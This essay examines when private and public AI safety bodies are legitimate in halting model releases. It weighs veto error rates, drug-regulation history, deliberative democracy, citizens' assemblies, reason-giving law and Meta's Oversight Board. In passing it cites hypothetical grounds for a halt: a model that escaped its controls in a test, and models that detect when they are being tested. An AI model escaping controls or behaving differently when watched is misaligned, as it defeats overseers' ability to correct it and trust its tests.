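| The body misses 90 per cent of the dangers that management missed | 297 C |
| The veto belongs to a third body, as accurate as the other two and independent of them | 127 C |

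People who disagree tenfold about how many models are unsafe will therefore disagree roughly tenfold about how bad a disaster must be to justify the veto. Values matter too, because somebody has to weigh deaths in a possible catastrophe against deaths that a delayed medicine could have prevented. The calculation also assumes that every unsafe release causes a disaster, which may make the veto look better than it is.

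Having more than two vetoes may not be better than having two, contrary to an objection that Fallon considers. In the last row of the table, the first two checks have already caught most of the unsafe models, so a third catches fewer, but it still blocks almost as many safe ones.

For a civilization-scale decision, L may be so large that the veto is worthwhile under any of these assumptions. The same calculation can then also favor halting every model. In the original example, management and the safety body together still release 9 unsafe models and 8,019 safe ones, or one unsafe model for every 891 safe ones. If a disaster is more than 891 times as bad as a wrong halt, it would be better to release nothing. This may be a good argument for waiting until tests improve. But C would rise if every company halted every model, because the world would lose all the benefits of advanced AI, including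 any help against other catastrophes.

### When the safety body relies on the company's tests

Fallon thinks extra vetoes make the most sense when the people who hold them have different perspectives. Judges, for example, see how a law affects a particular person, which legislators may not have foreseen. OpenAI's committee relies largely on the company's own tests, so if a test fails to reveal a danger, the company and the committee may both miss it.

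If the safety body misses 90 per cent of the dangers that management missed, it prevents 3 disasters instead of 21 but still wrongly halts 891 safe models. A disaster must then be at least 297 times as bad as a wrong halt to justify the veto. This body halts one in ten of the unsafe models that reach it and one in ten of the safe ones, so it does no better than picking a tenth of them at random.

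Shared tests might also make the body agree with management about safe models. If it wrongly blocked only 1 per cent of the models that management had correctly cleared, the figure would fall to about 30 C. A body that nearly always agrees with management has little effect, good or bad.

Managers may become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Fallon mentions a similar worry about legislators, which goes back to the nineteenth-century legal scholar James Bradley Thayer. Suppose managers miss 30 per cent of dangers when there is no safety body. If an independent body also misses 30 per cent, managers would have to miss every danger for as many unsafe models to get through as without it. If the body misses 90 per cent of what managers miss, they would only have to miss about 33 per cent. A weak check can therefore easily do more harm than good. The European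 Commission's power to test models itself, with outside experts, is valuable partly because it makes the second opinion more independent.

### Regulators who fear visible mistakes

The calculation assumes that a safety body sincerely compares the two kinds of mistake. A regulator may instead avoid the mistakes that people will blame it for. For example, a drug agency may fear approving a deadly drug more than delaying a life-saving one, because newspapers can name the patients a drug kills, while the families of people who died during a delay may never know that the drug would have saved them.

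In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, so her caution was right. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the law, and he argued that patients lost more than they gained. The law was probably not the only cause, because drug development also slowed in Britain. But Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find any case in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

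Later evidence suggests that the FDA is not always too cautious. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug the agency should accept, given the harm each disease does. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found the best limit was about 24 to 28 per cent, which made the usual limit far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual one was slightly too lenient.

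A public AI agency would probably face pressures like those on the FDA. It might become very strict after a small but embarrassing accident, even if the accident provided little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A private committee is more likely to be too lenient, because a company's employees and investors immediately notice the losses from a halt. The drug evidence is therefore a better argument against giving an agency unlimited discretion than against OpenAI's committee.

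### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule criticizes the habit of designing institutions mainly to prevent the worst abuse of power. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), he argues that precautions create risks of their own. Strict limits on a president may prevent tyranny, for example, but they may also leave the government too weak to handle an emergency, and frightened citizens may then turn to a dictator. Vermeule wants constitution-makers to compare all the risks, including those that precautions create.

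Competition between AI companies can also weaken the case for a halt. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model half the time, the safety body prevents only half as many disasters, so in the original example L must exceed about 85 C instead of 42 C. If the rival is more careless than the company that stopped, the halt could make a disaster more likely, in which case no value of L would justify it.

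One way to reduce wrong halts is to veto only clear mistakes. Fallon notes that Vermeule has defended a rule of this kind for courts. Suppose a safety body halts a model only when the evidence of danger is very strong, so that it misses 60 per cent of dangers but blocks only 1 per cent of safe models. Compared with the body in the original example, it would prevent 12 disasters instead of 21 and wrongly halt about 89 models instead of 891. Its veto would do more good than harm if a disaster were more than about seven times as bad as a wrong halt. But the original body would still be better if a disaster were more than about 89 times as bad, because it prevents nine more disasters. A clear-mistake rule therefore suits ordinary harms better than civilization-scale ones.

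### Why good results may not give a right to decide

Suppose a hacker is better than any committee at recognizing dangerous models, and secretly disables them before their release. She could easily be accurate enough to hold a veto under the two-veto calculation, but few people would say that she has the right to decide which models the world may use. The calculation shows only that somebody should have a veto, and many groups might be accurate enough to hold it.

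Political philosophers disagree about whether good results can ever be enough to give a government the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by A. John Simmons, who imagines one country annexing part of another and then governing it justly. The annexed people may be no worse off, but Simmons thinks the new government has no right to rule them without their consent. Those who think good results can be enough can reply that the example seems wrong only because real annexations are usually violent and unjust.

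Raz faces similar objections. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A client may be wise to follow an excellent financial adviser's instructions, but does not wrong the adviser by ignoring them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also fails to explain when a democratic government is legitimate.

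Fallon gives results a more modest role. He thinks legitimacy has several sources, so an undemocratic institution can make a government more legitimate by preventing serious wrongs. But he assumes that a majority or supermajority originally chose to create the institution and that elected representatives still make most of the laws. He suggests that a hereditary dictator who protected most rights well might still lack legitimacy. An AI agency created by Congress could meet these conditions, but a trust created by Anthropic's founders could not.

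Estlund also thinks results matter, since otherwise a government could save money by replacing elections with coin tosses. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because people with very different opinions can see that trials have features that tend to produce correct verdicts. Each side presents evidence and questions the other's witnesses, and the jurors discuss the case before they vote. A vigilante who identified criminals more accurately than any jury would still have no right to punish them. Unlike the vigilante, OpenAI's committee has a legal basis for its powers, but it has nothing like cross-examination.

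## Public deliberation as a source of legitimacy

Deliberative democrats want political decisions to be made much as juries make theirs, by hearing both sides and discussing the case before voting. They consider a decision legitimate when its makers could justify it, in a fair exchange of reasons, to the people it binds. Counting votes is not enough, because a majority can outvote the same people every time without ever answering their objections.

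Public deliberation has to include people whose views seem foolish. The philosopher Cristina Lafont compares politics with science to explain why (Lafont, 2020, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*). Scientists can ignore a theory that others have disproved, because they only want the right answer. Citizens who pass a law also force others to obey it, and those others have an equal right to help make it. A majority therefore owes the minority an answer to its actual objections, even those the majority thinks are mistaken. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a risky model and a safety body that stops one both owe the public an answer.

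### Rawls on courts and public reason

Courts are unelected, but they have to give reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls called a supreme court "the exemplar of public reason". Public reason consists of arguments that citizens with different religions and philosophies can all be expected to accept. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about the soul, but both can argue from equal voting rights or religious freedom. They can also use common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings.

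Zurn's *Constitutional Interpretation and Public Reason* explains why Rawls singled out courts. Legislators may simply follow what most voters want, but a supreme court should rely only on political values that citizens share. The public can then learn from its opinions to argue in the same way. Rawls used courts to illustrate an idea, not to justify judicial review, and he thought legislators could also reason like this if they chose. Zurn doubts that real courts reason this way. The US Supreme Court mostly gives technical legal reasons, and seldom appeals to the moral principles Rawls had in mind.

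A safety body has few precedents to follow, so it could discuss the moral question more openly than a court does. But Rawls's limit on controversial science would restrict the evidence it could use. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ enormously, so a body that halted a model because of one of them would be relying on a claim that many reasonable people reject. It could better justify the decision with a result that other laboratories could repeat, such as a test in which the model helped novices make a dangerous virus.

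Rawls's later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applies public reason to judges, government officials and candidates for office. Anthropic's trustees are none of these, although their choices may affect more people than most officials' choices do.

### Alexy on representation by argument

In *Constitutional Rights, Democracy, and Representation*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2014) defends judicial review by claiming that a constitutional court represents the people, as a parliament does, but by different means. Voters choose a parliament and can dismiss it, but they cannot dismiss the judges, so a court represents them mainly through its arguments. It can do so only if those arguments are sound and enough people eventually accept them because they are sound.

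Alexy illustrates such arguments with German cases. Judges grade how seriously a measure restricts a right and how strong the reasons for it are. Making tobacco companies print health warnings restricts them only lightly, and smoking is very dangerous, so the warnings are easy to justify. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German authorities searched official records for possible terrorists, using details such as men's religion and native country. The Constitutional Court considered this a serious restriction, which a concrete danger could have justified but a general threat of terrorism could not. One judge dissented because she thought the restriction was light.

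An AI safety body could grade its halts in the same way, from a two-week delay, which restricts a company lightly, to a permanent ban, which restricts it seriously. The fear that advanced models are dangerous is like a general threat of terrorism, while a test in which one model escaped its controls is evidence of a concrete danger. This suggests that a body should use only short halts until it has evidence that a particular model is dangerous. That rule may be too strict for civilization-scale decisions, where the possible harm is so great that even a general danger might justify a serious restriction.

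Alexy also thinks courts should leave the choice to parliament when the two sides weigh the same, and sometimes when the facts are uncertain. The facts about AI risk are nearly always uncertain, so a safety body that followed this advice would often have to defer to the legislature, which is difficult if the legislature has not decided anything.

The constitutional scholar Mattias Kumm objected that if good arguments were enough, a council of hereditary philosopher-kings could represent the people. Alexy accepted the objection and now requires at least an indirect link to elections, such as appointment by elected representatives. The European Commission has such a link, but Anthropic's trustees do not.

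Kyritsis makes a more basic objection, that calling judges representatives adds little if their authority comes from the correctness of their reasoning. In *Argumentative Representation and Democracy* (2023), Buriticá-Arango and Gaviria-Mira add that Alexy does not explain when courts tend to decide better than parliaments. Without that explanation, Alexy's theory is open to Estlund's reply to experts, that being correct does not give anyone authority over others.

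### Lafont on the right to reopen a debate

Lafont defends judicial review because it lets ordinary citizens who have lost a vote take their objection to court, and the court has to answer it with reasons. If they lose there too, they can use those reasons to challenge the decision later. Lafont calls this "a unilateral power to reopen the public debate". In Massachusetts, for example, seven couples brought the case that led to the same-sex marriage ruling of 2003, and people were soon debating the issue far beyond the court.

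According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a commentary on Lafont's book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a lawsuit also lets citizens turn a debate about whether a law is wise into one about whether it is constitutional. Giuffré, another critic, objects that strong-form review makes a court's decision hard to revise, so the losing side may have to accept it even if they disagree. If so, Lafont's argument supports weak-form review better than the strong-form review used in the United States.

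Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has a known procedure for a member of the public to start a case. A citizen who thinks a model is too dangerous cannot require them to respond, and neither can a patient who objects to a halt. Lafont's defense of courts therefore does not yet apply to these bodies, though they could adopt such a procedure.

### Why Lafont rejects blind deference to experts and assemblies

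Lafont accepts that people have to delegate many decisions, but thinks they should not defer blindly. A person defers blindly, in Lafont's sense, if she has no reason to expect others to decide as she would have with the right information and time to think. A voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows little about taxes and supports a party that shares her values does not.

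Her objection applies to experts even when they are likely to be right. Suppose a safety committee correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and accepts that risk for the sake of faster medical research. Someone who would refuse this gamble had no reason to expect the committee to refuse it. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont calls proposals to rely on experts in this way "expertocratic shortcuts".

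Choosing ordinary people by lot does not solve the problem, because a random sample of the public shares the public's disagreements. Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes 60 to 40 to accept the gamble. A woman outside the assembly can assume that some members think as she does, but she can't tell whether most of them voted for or against it unless she studies the question herself.

Citizens' consent to an arrangement is not enough to make it self-government. Lafont points out that people who let a dictator make every decision are not governing themselves, even if they agreed to it freely and can change their minds later. This also counts against defending AI safety bodies as a way for citizens to bind themselves.

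Lafont wants assemblies to inform public debate, not replace it. For example, an assembly could study a new issue, such as AI, and publish the best arguments on each side before most people have formed an opinion.

The political theorist Robert Goodin asked whether Lafont's own view also requires blind deference, since the losers in court still have to obey. She replied that they get reasons, which they can use to reopen the debate. That is a good answer for people who lose an argument about a halt, but people killed by a release they argued against cannot reopen the debate.

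### Landemore's case for choosing citizens by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has much more confidence in random selection. She argues that a randomly chosen assembly gives everyone an equal chance to take part and brings together people who think differently, who may notice problems that a group of similar experts would miss. The members also have time to question experts and one another, which most voters do not. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes using such assemblies for AI.

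When Waldron's citizen asks, "Why them? Why not me?", Landemore can answer that random selection gave everyone the same chance. But for a global assembly of 1,000 people, that chance would be about one in eight million, so nearly everyone would still have to live with a decision made by strangers.

A referendum can answer part of Lafont's objection. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. The assembly's recommendation was not binding, and people outside it had months to argue about the issue before they voted.

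Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a worldwide consultation that uses AI models to ask people what they want from the technology. Online discussions among participants would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, each of which could revise the earlier results. The plan also includes referendums where possible.

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggested using an assembly to set the pace of AI development. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), compares the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt. All the hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but any of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only if he doubts the others will stay. A slowdown would therefore need inspectors who can see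 whether everyone is complying and a witness all sides believe. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) makes a more limited proposal for the United States. One hundred randomly chosen citizens would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models, similar to the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. To sell a model to the federal government, a company would have to train it on one of the three. The citizens would first spend three months learning about AI from materials prepared by experts in government and industry. Those experts could influence the result considerably, so somebody would need to check that the materials were fair.

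### Whether OpenAI's board failed because it lacked legitimacy

Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, apply similar ideas to the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. They think the board was so easily "steamrolled" partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four people had made the decision and hardly explained it to the staff or the public. Landemore and Tasioulas take no position on whether Altman deserved to go. They think a body with a better claim to represent humanity, such as a citizens' assembly, would do more to contain the risks of AI.

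A simpler explanation is that staff and investors held the power. Even if the board had explained itself very well, employees might not have dropped their threat to leave for Microsoft, since many had money at stake.

The two explanations are compatible, because the employees' threat worked only if they were willing to carry it out, and people are less willing to defy a decision they consider legitimate. But only perceived legitimacy can reduce their willingness to defy it.

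The US Supreme Court shows how much perceived legitimacy can achieve. When it settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, the losing side quickly complied, and the Court's public standing did not measurably fall. Unlike the losing candidate's supporters, however, OpenAI's employees could come close to taking their organization with them to a competitor.

The simpler explanation therefore probably accounts for more of what happened. A citizens' assembly would have been harder to ignore than four directors, and explaining its reasons clearly might have kept some employees on its side. It would still have been vulnerable if most employees had left for Microsoft.

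### Experiments in public deliberation about AI

Several companies and public bodies have asked ordinary people to help set rules for AI and related technology. Landemore gives figures for the companies' exercises. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describe two recent examples of public participation.

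| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | AI chatbots |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make predictions and decisions |
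| Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 residents | The county's own use of AI |

Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had chosen, and the model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. The company later added one of these principles, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from Claude, and without a similar public exercise. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week. The interviews reached far more people than the earlier exercise, but the users did not discuss anything with one another.

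In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. She also describes Meta's two forums on AI as one-off pilots. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, is more positive about Meta's program, which he helped build, and reports that it has grown into a joint effort by several companies.

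The Stanford participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which the state has since repealed and replaced, and researchers compared their views with those of control groups. In Snohomish County, officials selected residents by criteria such as age, gender, background and where they lived. The residents worked for about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They made 35 recommendations on subjects such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, and county council members said they would consider making them law.

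These exercises are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI policy and make detailed proposals. They are weaker evidence about safety vetoes, because the participants had no power to stop a model, the organizers could ignore any result they disliked, and the discussions were not about how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

### Whether people prefer experts or juries

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested how the public sees different kinds of decision-makers. They showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove controversial posts or leave them up. Each participant saw four decisions, one each from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. Participants then rated each decision-maker on five questions, such as whether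 they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it.

The expert panel did best, although the researchers had expected the jury to. On a scale with a range of 20 points, the panel scored about 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. The other differences were too small to support a conclusion. At the end, participants also compared the four directly, and some named more than one.

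| Decision-maker | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. A safety body that stops a popular model should therefore expect many people to question its authority, whatever procedure it used.

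The sample was small and better educated than the American public, and removing a post is much less serious than stopping an AI model. The participants also read only short descriptions of each process, so the study measured first impressions of a jury, not reactions to a real one. Still, Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

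Random selection may also reassure people less than its supporters hope. Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien in which people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they thought its members were like them. They wanted the assembly to include people who shared the trait most relevant to the issue, but also people from the opposing camp. Lafont adds that no survey can settle whether people ought to defer to an assembly.

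### Deliberation when a decision is urgent

A safety body may have only weeks to decide whether to stop a model, but the citizens in Frazier's proposal would need three months just to learn the basics. Even the fastest stage of Landemore's global plan would take months to produce a draft, although AI companies could put a question to hundreds of millions of users in a week. She warns that AI models might distort the answers when summarizing them, because some models are more secular or more individualist than any society in a large international survey of values.

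A temporary halt can start a public debate, much as a lawsuit can. If a committee stopped a model for two months and explained the danger, legislators, scientists and patients could argue about whether the halt should continue. But if a full explanation would help someone carry out an attack, the committee might have to describe the danger in general terms, and the public would then know too little to judge whether the halt was justified.

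The public debate could also take place before an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an online essay, argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes secrecy. They are much better suited to deciding in advance how much risk a society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. An assembly could also review afterwards whether officials had stayed within those limits.

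Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. A year later, one group of experts puts the chance for a new model at one in 1,000, and another puts it at one in a million. The safety body cannot use the limit to decide which group to believe. So the assembly would also need to decide what should happen when experts disagree, such as whether the company must prove the model safe or the safety body must prove it dangerous. That is partly a question of values, so ordinary citizens can reasonably answer it.

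A limit set in advance could also become outdated. People might accept more risk from a model that could cure a common cancer than from one that only writes better advertisements, and the assembly could not foresee every benefit. Frazier would let each new council revise the previous council's choices, and would let the government's AI testing center reconvene the council early if AI capabilities changed enough. An assembly on acceptable risk could use similar rules.

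Lafont would still object if the assembly's limit took effect without a wider debate. A country's legislature or voters could adopt the limit, as Irish voters did with their assembly's recommendation on abortion, but no such vote exists for the whole world. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Companies and governments that ignored the constitution might damage their reputations or lose access to joint research and computing deals, but they could still release the model.

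## Accountability through published reasons

A safety body that has no time to consult the public can still explain its decisions. Voters cannot remove a federal judge or one of Anthropic's trustees, so published reasons may be the only thing outsiders can hold these people to.

### How giving a reason limits later decisions

A reason covers more cases than the decision it supports. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) gives the example of a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, which implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, when a court gives a reason in one case, people expect it to follow that reason in later ones. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because others will rely on it. The court may still treat a later case differently, but it has to explain how the cases differ.

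Suppose a committee halts a model because, in a test, it gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Six months later another model gets the same result, but a rival has just overtaken its developer, whose managers are desperate to release something. If the committee clears the second model, anyone who read the first decision can ask what has changed. If the committee had published no reasons, outsiders could not tell that it had treated two similar models differently.

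Writing reasons down can also expose a mistake before the decision is final. Judges sometimes complain that a judgment "will not write", meaning they cannot find a good legal argument for the result they had in mind. A committee member who drafts an explanation for a halt might likewise notice that all the alarming evidence comes from one test that nobody has repeated.

Publishing reasons makes a body less flexible, since nobody can foresee every case that a reason will cover. In 1948 the Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing agreements not to sell houses to people of certain races. It reasoned that when a court enforces private discrimination, the state is discriminating. That reasoning would also have applied to many wills, contracts and trespass cases, and the Court was not willing to go that far. A safety body could also give too broad a reason. If it halted a model because the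 model could detect when it was being tested, it might have to halt most other recent models as well. A careful body may therefore prefer narrow reasons, although these give companies less guidance.

Schauer also points out that courts explain fewer of their decisions than people suppose. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts. In its 2006 term the Supreme Court received 8,922 requests to hear a case and decided only 73 with full opinions. A safety body could reasonably leave routine decisions unexplained too, but not decisions that affect all of civilization.

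### Why unelected officials owe reasons

Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, observes that lawyers in the United States and Europe usually treat reasons as a tool that lets a judge check a decision and helps the person affected work out whether to challenge it. Mashaw thinks giving reasons also has a deeper justification. An official who coerces people without explanation treats them as objects rather than as people who can assess her argument and answer it.

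Mashaw considers the link between voters and most officials too weak to justify what the officials do. These officials claim authority because they know more than other people, and the reasons they give are the only evidence that they have used this knowledge. The same is true of a safety body. If it approves a model without giving reasons, the public can't tell whether its members studied all of the test results or none of them.

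American law requires agencies to give reasons mainly to the companies they regulate. The people whom the regulations protect often cannot demand an explanation, because courts seldom review an agency's refusal to act. An AI agency that did the same would have to explain to a company why it halted a model, but would not have to explain to the public why it let a dangerous one through. Mashaw's argument implies that it should explain both decisions. He quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall, who answered the complaint that giving reasons is too much work by saying that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist."

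Mashaw writes about officials who already have legal authority. Giving reasons cannot create that authority, but it can help people accept it and make it harder to abuse.

### How American courts test an agency's reasons

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganize a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. These would have helped give them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares as other investors could, saying that earlier court decisions required it to refuse.

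The Supreme Court read those decisions and found that they did not. The commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on the commission's experience of how much power managers have during a reorganization. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the commission had not relied on it when making the decision.

The commission reconsidered the case, gave its experience as the reason, and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision. Although the managers lost either way, the rule forced the commission to find a reason that it was willing to defend and that other companies could quote back to it.

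Courts demand less explanation from elected legislatures than from agencies. Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. One possible explanation is that legislators have to answer to voters, while an agency can account for its decisions only by giving reasons for them.

Justice Byron White's opinion in *State Farm* (1983) concerned a federal agency that had reversed its own decision. In 1977 the road safety agency ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it thought could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency said it could no longer predict a large increase in seatbelt use, and cancelled the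 whole requirement.

All nine justices found this unreasonable, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. The industry's lawyers later offered several arguments against airbags, but the agency had made none of them. Five justices also rejected the agency's reasoning about seatbelts. White accepted that an agency must often act on incomplete evidence. But it cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty" and has to explain what evidence it has and how that evidence leads to its decision.

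Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented on the seatbelt question, thought the election of a new president was a perfectly good reason for an agency to reweigh costs and benefits. A private safety body cannot justify a change that way, because no election has changed its instructions.

After *State Farm*, the government issued a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, as the U.S. Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court. Unlike in *Chenery*, review of the agency's reasons changed the outcome.

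*State Farm* is a useful model for AI because the reviewer can know less than the body it reviews. The justices did not need to know how to design an airbag to see that the agency had not discussed airbags. Similarly, a reviewer could notice that a committee had banned a model without asking whether the company could remove the model's most dangerous ability, or had cleared a model without mentioning the one test it failed.

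Mashaw warns that courts may also seriously impede an agency's work by asking for more and more reasons. He and David Harfst had earlier found that the road safety agency responded to hostile courts by largely replacing new rules with recalls of defective cars. An AI agency that expected years of litigation after every halt might stop ordering halts.

### Four conditions from health care rationing

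Health services have to refuse some patients treatments that might help them. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed "accountability for reasonableness" as a way to make such refusals legitimate. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of English health authorities, explains the proposal's premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the proposal's four conditions, which might apply to a safety body as follows.

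| Condition | What it requires | Example for a safety body |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant | A failed safety test is relevant, but a member's shares in a rival are not |
| Publicity | Public access to decisions and the reasons for them | The body explains both halts and approvals |
| Appeals | A way to challenge decisions and have them revised | Patients, companies or outside scientists can submit new evidence |
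| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation that upholds the other three conditions | A court or regulator can make the body reconsider |

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which drugs the public health service should pay for. It publishes its reasoning and hears appeals. When NICE restricted an Alzheimer's drug, the company that sold it, Eisai, wanted to check the economic model behind the decision. NICE provided a copy that Eisai could read but not run with different assumptions. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair. Similarly, a safety body's explanation may be clear but impossible to test if nobody else can repeat the calculation or experiment behind it.

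The relevance condition, like Rawls's idea of public reason, excludes some bad arguments but provides no way to weigh good ones against each other, such as the hope of faster cures against the risk of catastrophe. Daniels and Sabin think a fair process will make such decisions more acceptable to the people who lose. The effect may be small, since the Facebook users in the content moderation experiment cared more about the outcome than about who had decided it.

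### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the private body that most resembles a court. It reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts against the company's own rules and international human rights law, and publishes its reasoning. Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether a post stays up or comes down. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly.

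By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the board had decided 20 cases, about one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's decision in 14 of those cases, and in 2023 it overturned about 90 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. The board chooses its cases and many of them involve obvious errors, so these figures do not show that Meta is usually wrong. In the podcast discussion by Frazier and colleagues, Klonick said that Meta was often happy to correct such errors.

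The board's most famous decision resembles *State Farm*. In 2021 it agreed that Facebook was right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but it objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty that Facebook's rules did not include. The board gave the company six months to choose and justify a penalty. Facebook settled on two years and published rules for similar cases.

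Meta has also obeyed rulings that could have hurt it badly. In 2023 the board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalled that the board's members feared Hun Sen would ban Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta took the video down but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

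Yoshino nevertheless thinks the recommendations have had more influence than the rulings. A recommendation can address why moderators misread a certain kind of post, whereas a ruling may correct only one such error. For example, Meta began labeling manipulated media more widely after the board advised it to. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and says that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is the board's own count, and a company can adopt part of a recommendation while ignoring the most burdensome part.

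One of the board's founding members describes its weaknesses in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). Meta chose many of the first members and is still the board's only source of money, although the board now recruits its own members. The board also has little control over Meta's broader choices. When Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticize Meta afterwards for announcing the changes hastily and without showing that it had studied their effect on human rights.

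### The case for similar boards in AI

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, want AI companies to create similar bodies. They think such a body should have funding that the company cannot take back, and members from around the world who serve fixed terms and choose their own colleagues. It should apply standards that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient. It should publish its decisions and the reasons for them, and the company should have to respond publicly to both its rulings and its advice.

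Frazier doubted that the Oversight Board's model would transfer easily to AI. Deciding whether a post encourages suicide is simple compared with deciding whether to develop an AI agent that could replace thousands of workers, which few people know enough to do well. A board for AI would also need to act before a release. The Oversight Board took 12 days to reach its first expedited decisions, in December 2023, but those concerned two videos that anyone could watch. An AI board would have to review months of test results.

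Companies may also have little reason to create such boards. Meta set up its own during a crisis, when critics blamed it for a privacy scandal and for contributing to the massacre of Rohingya people in Myanmar. Klonick said several other platforms considered a similar board but decided against it, because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis too. He and Lemos urge them to act sooner, because waiting would be too late if the crisis were a catastrophe.

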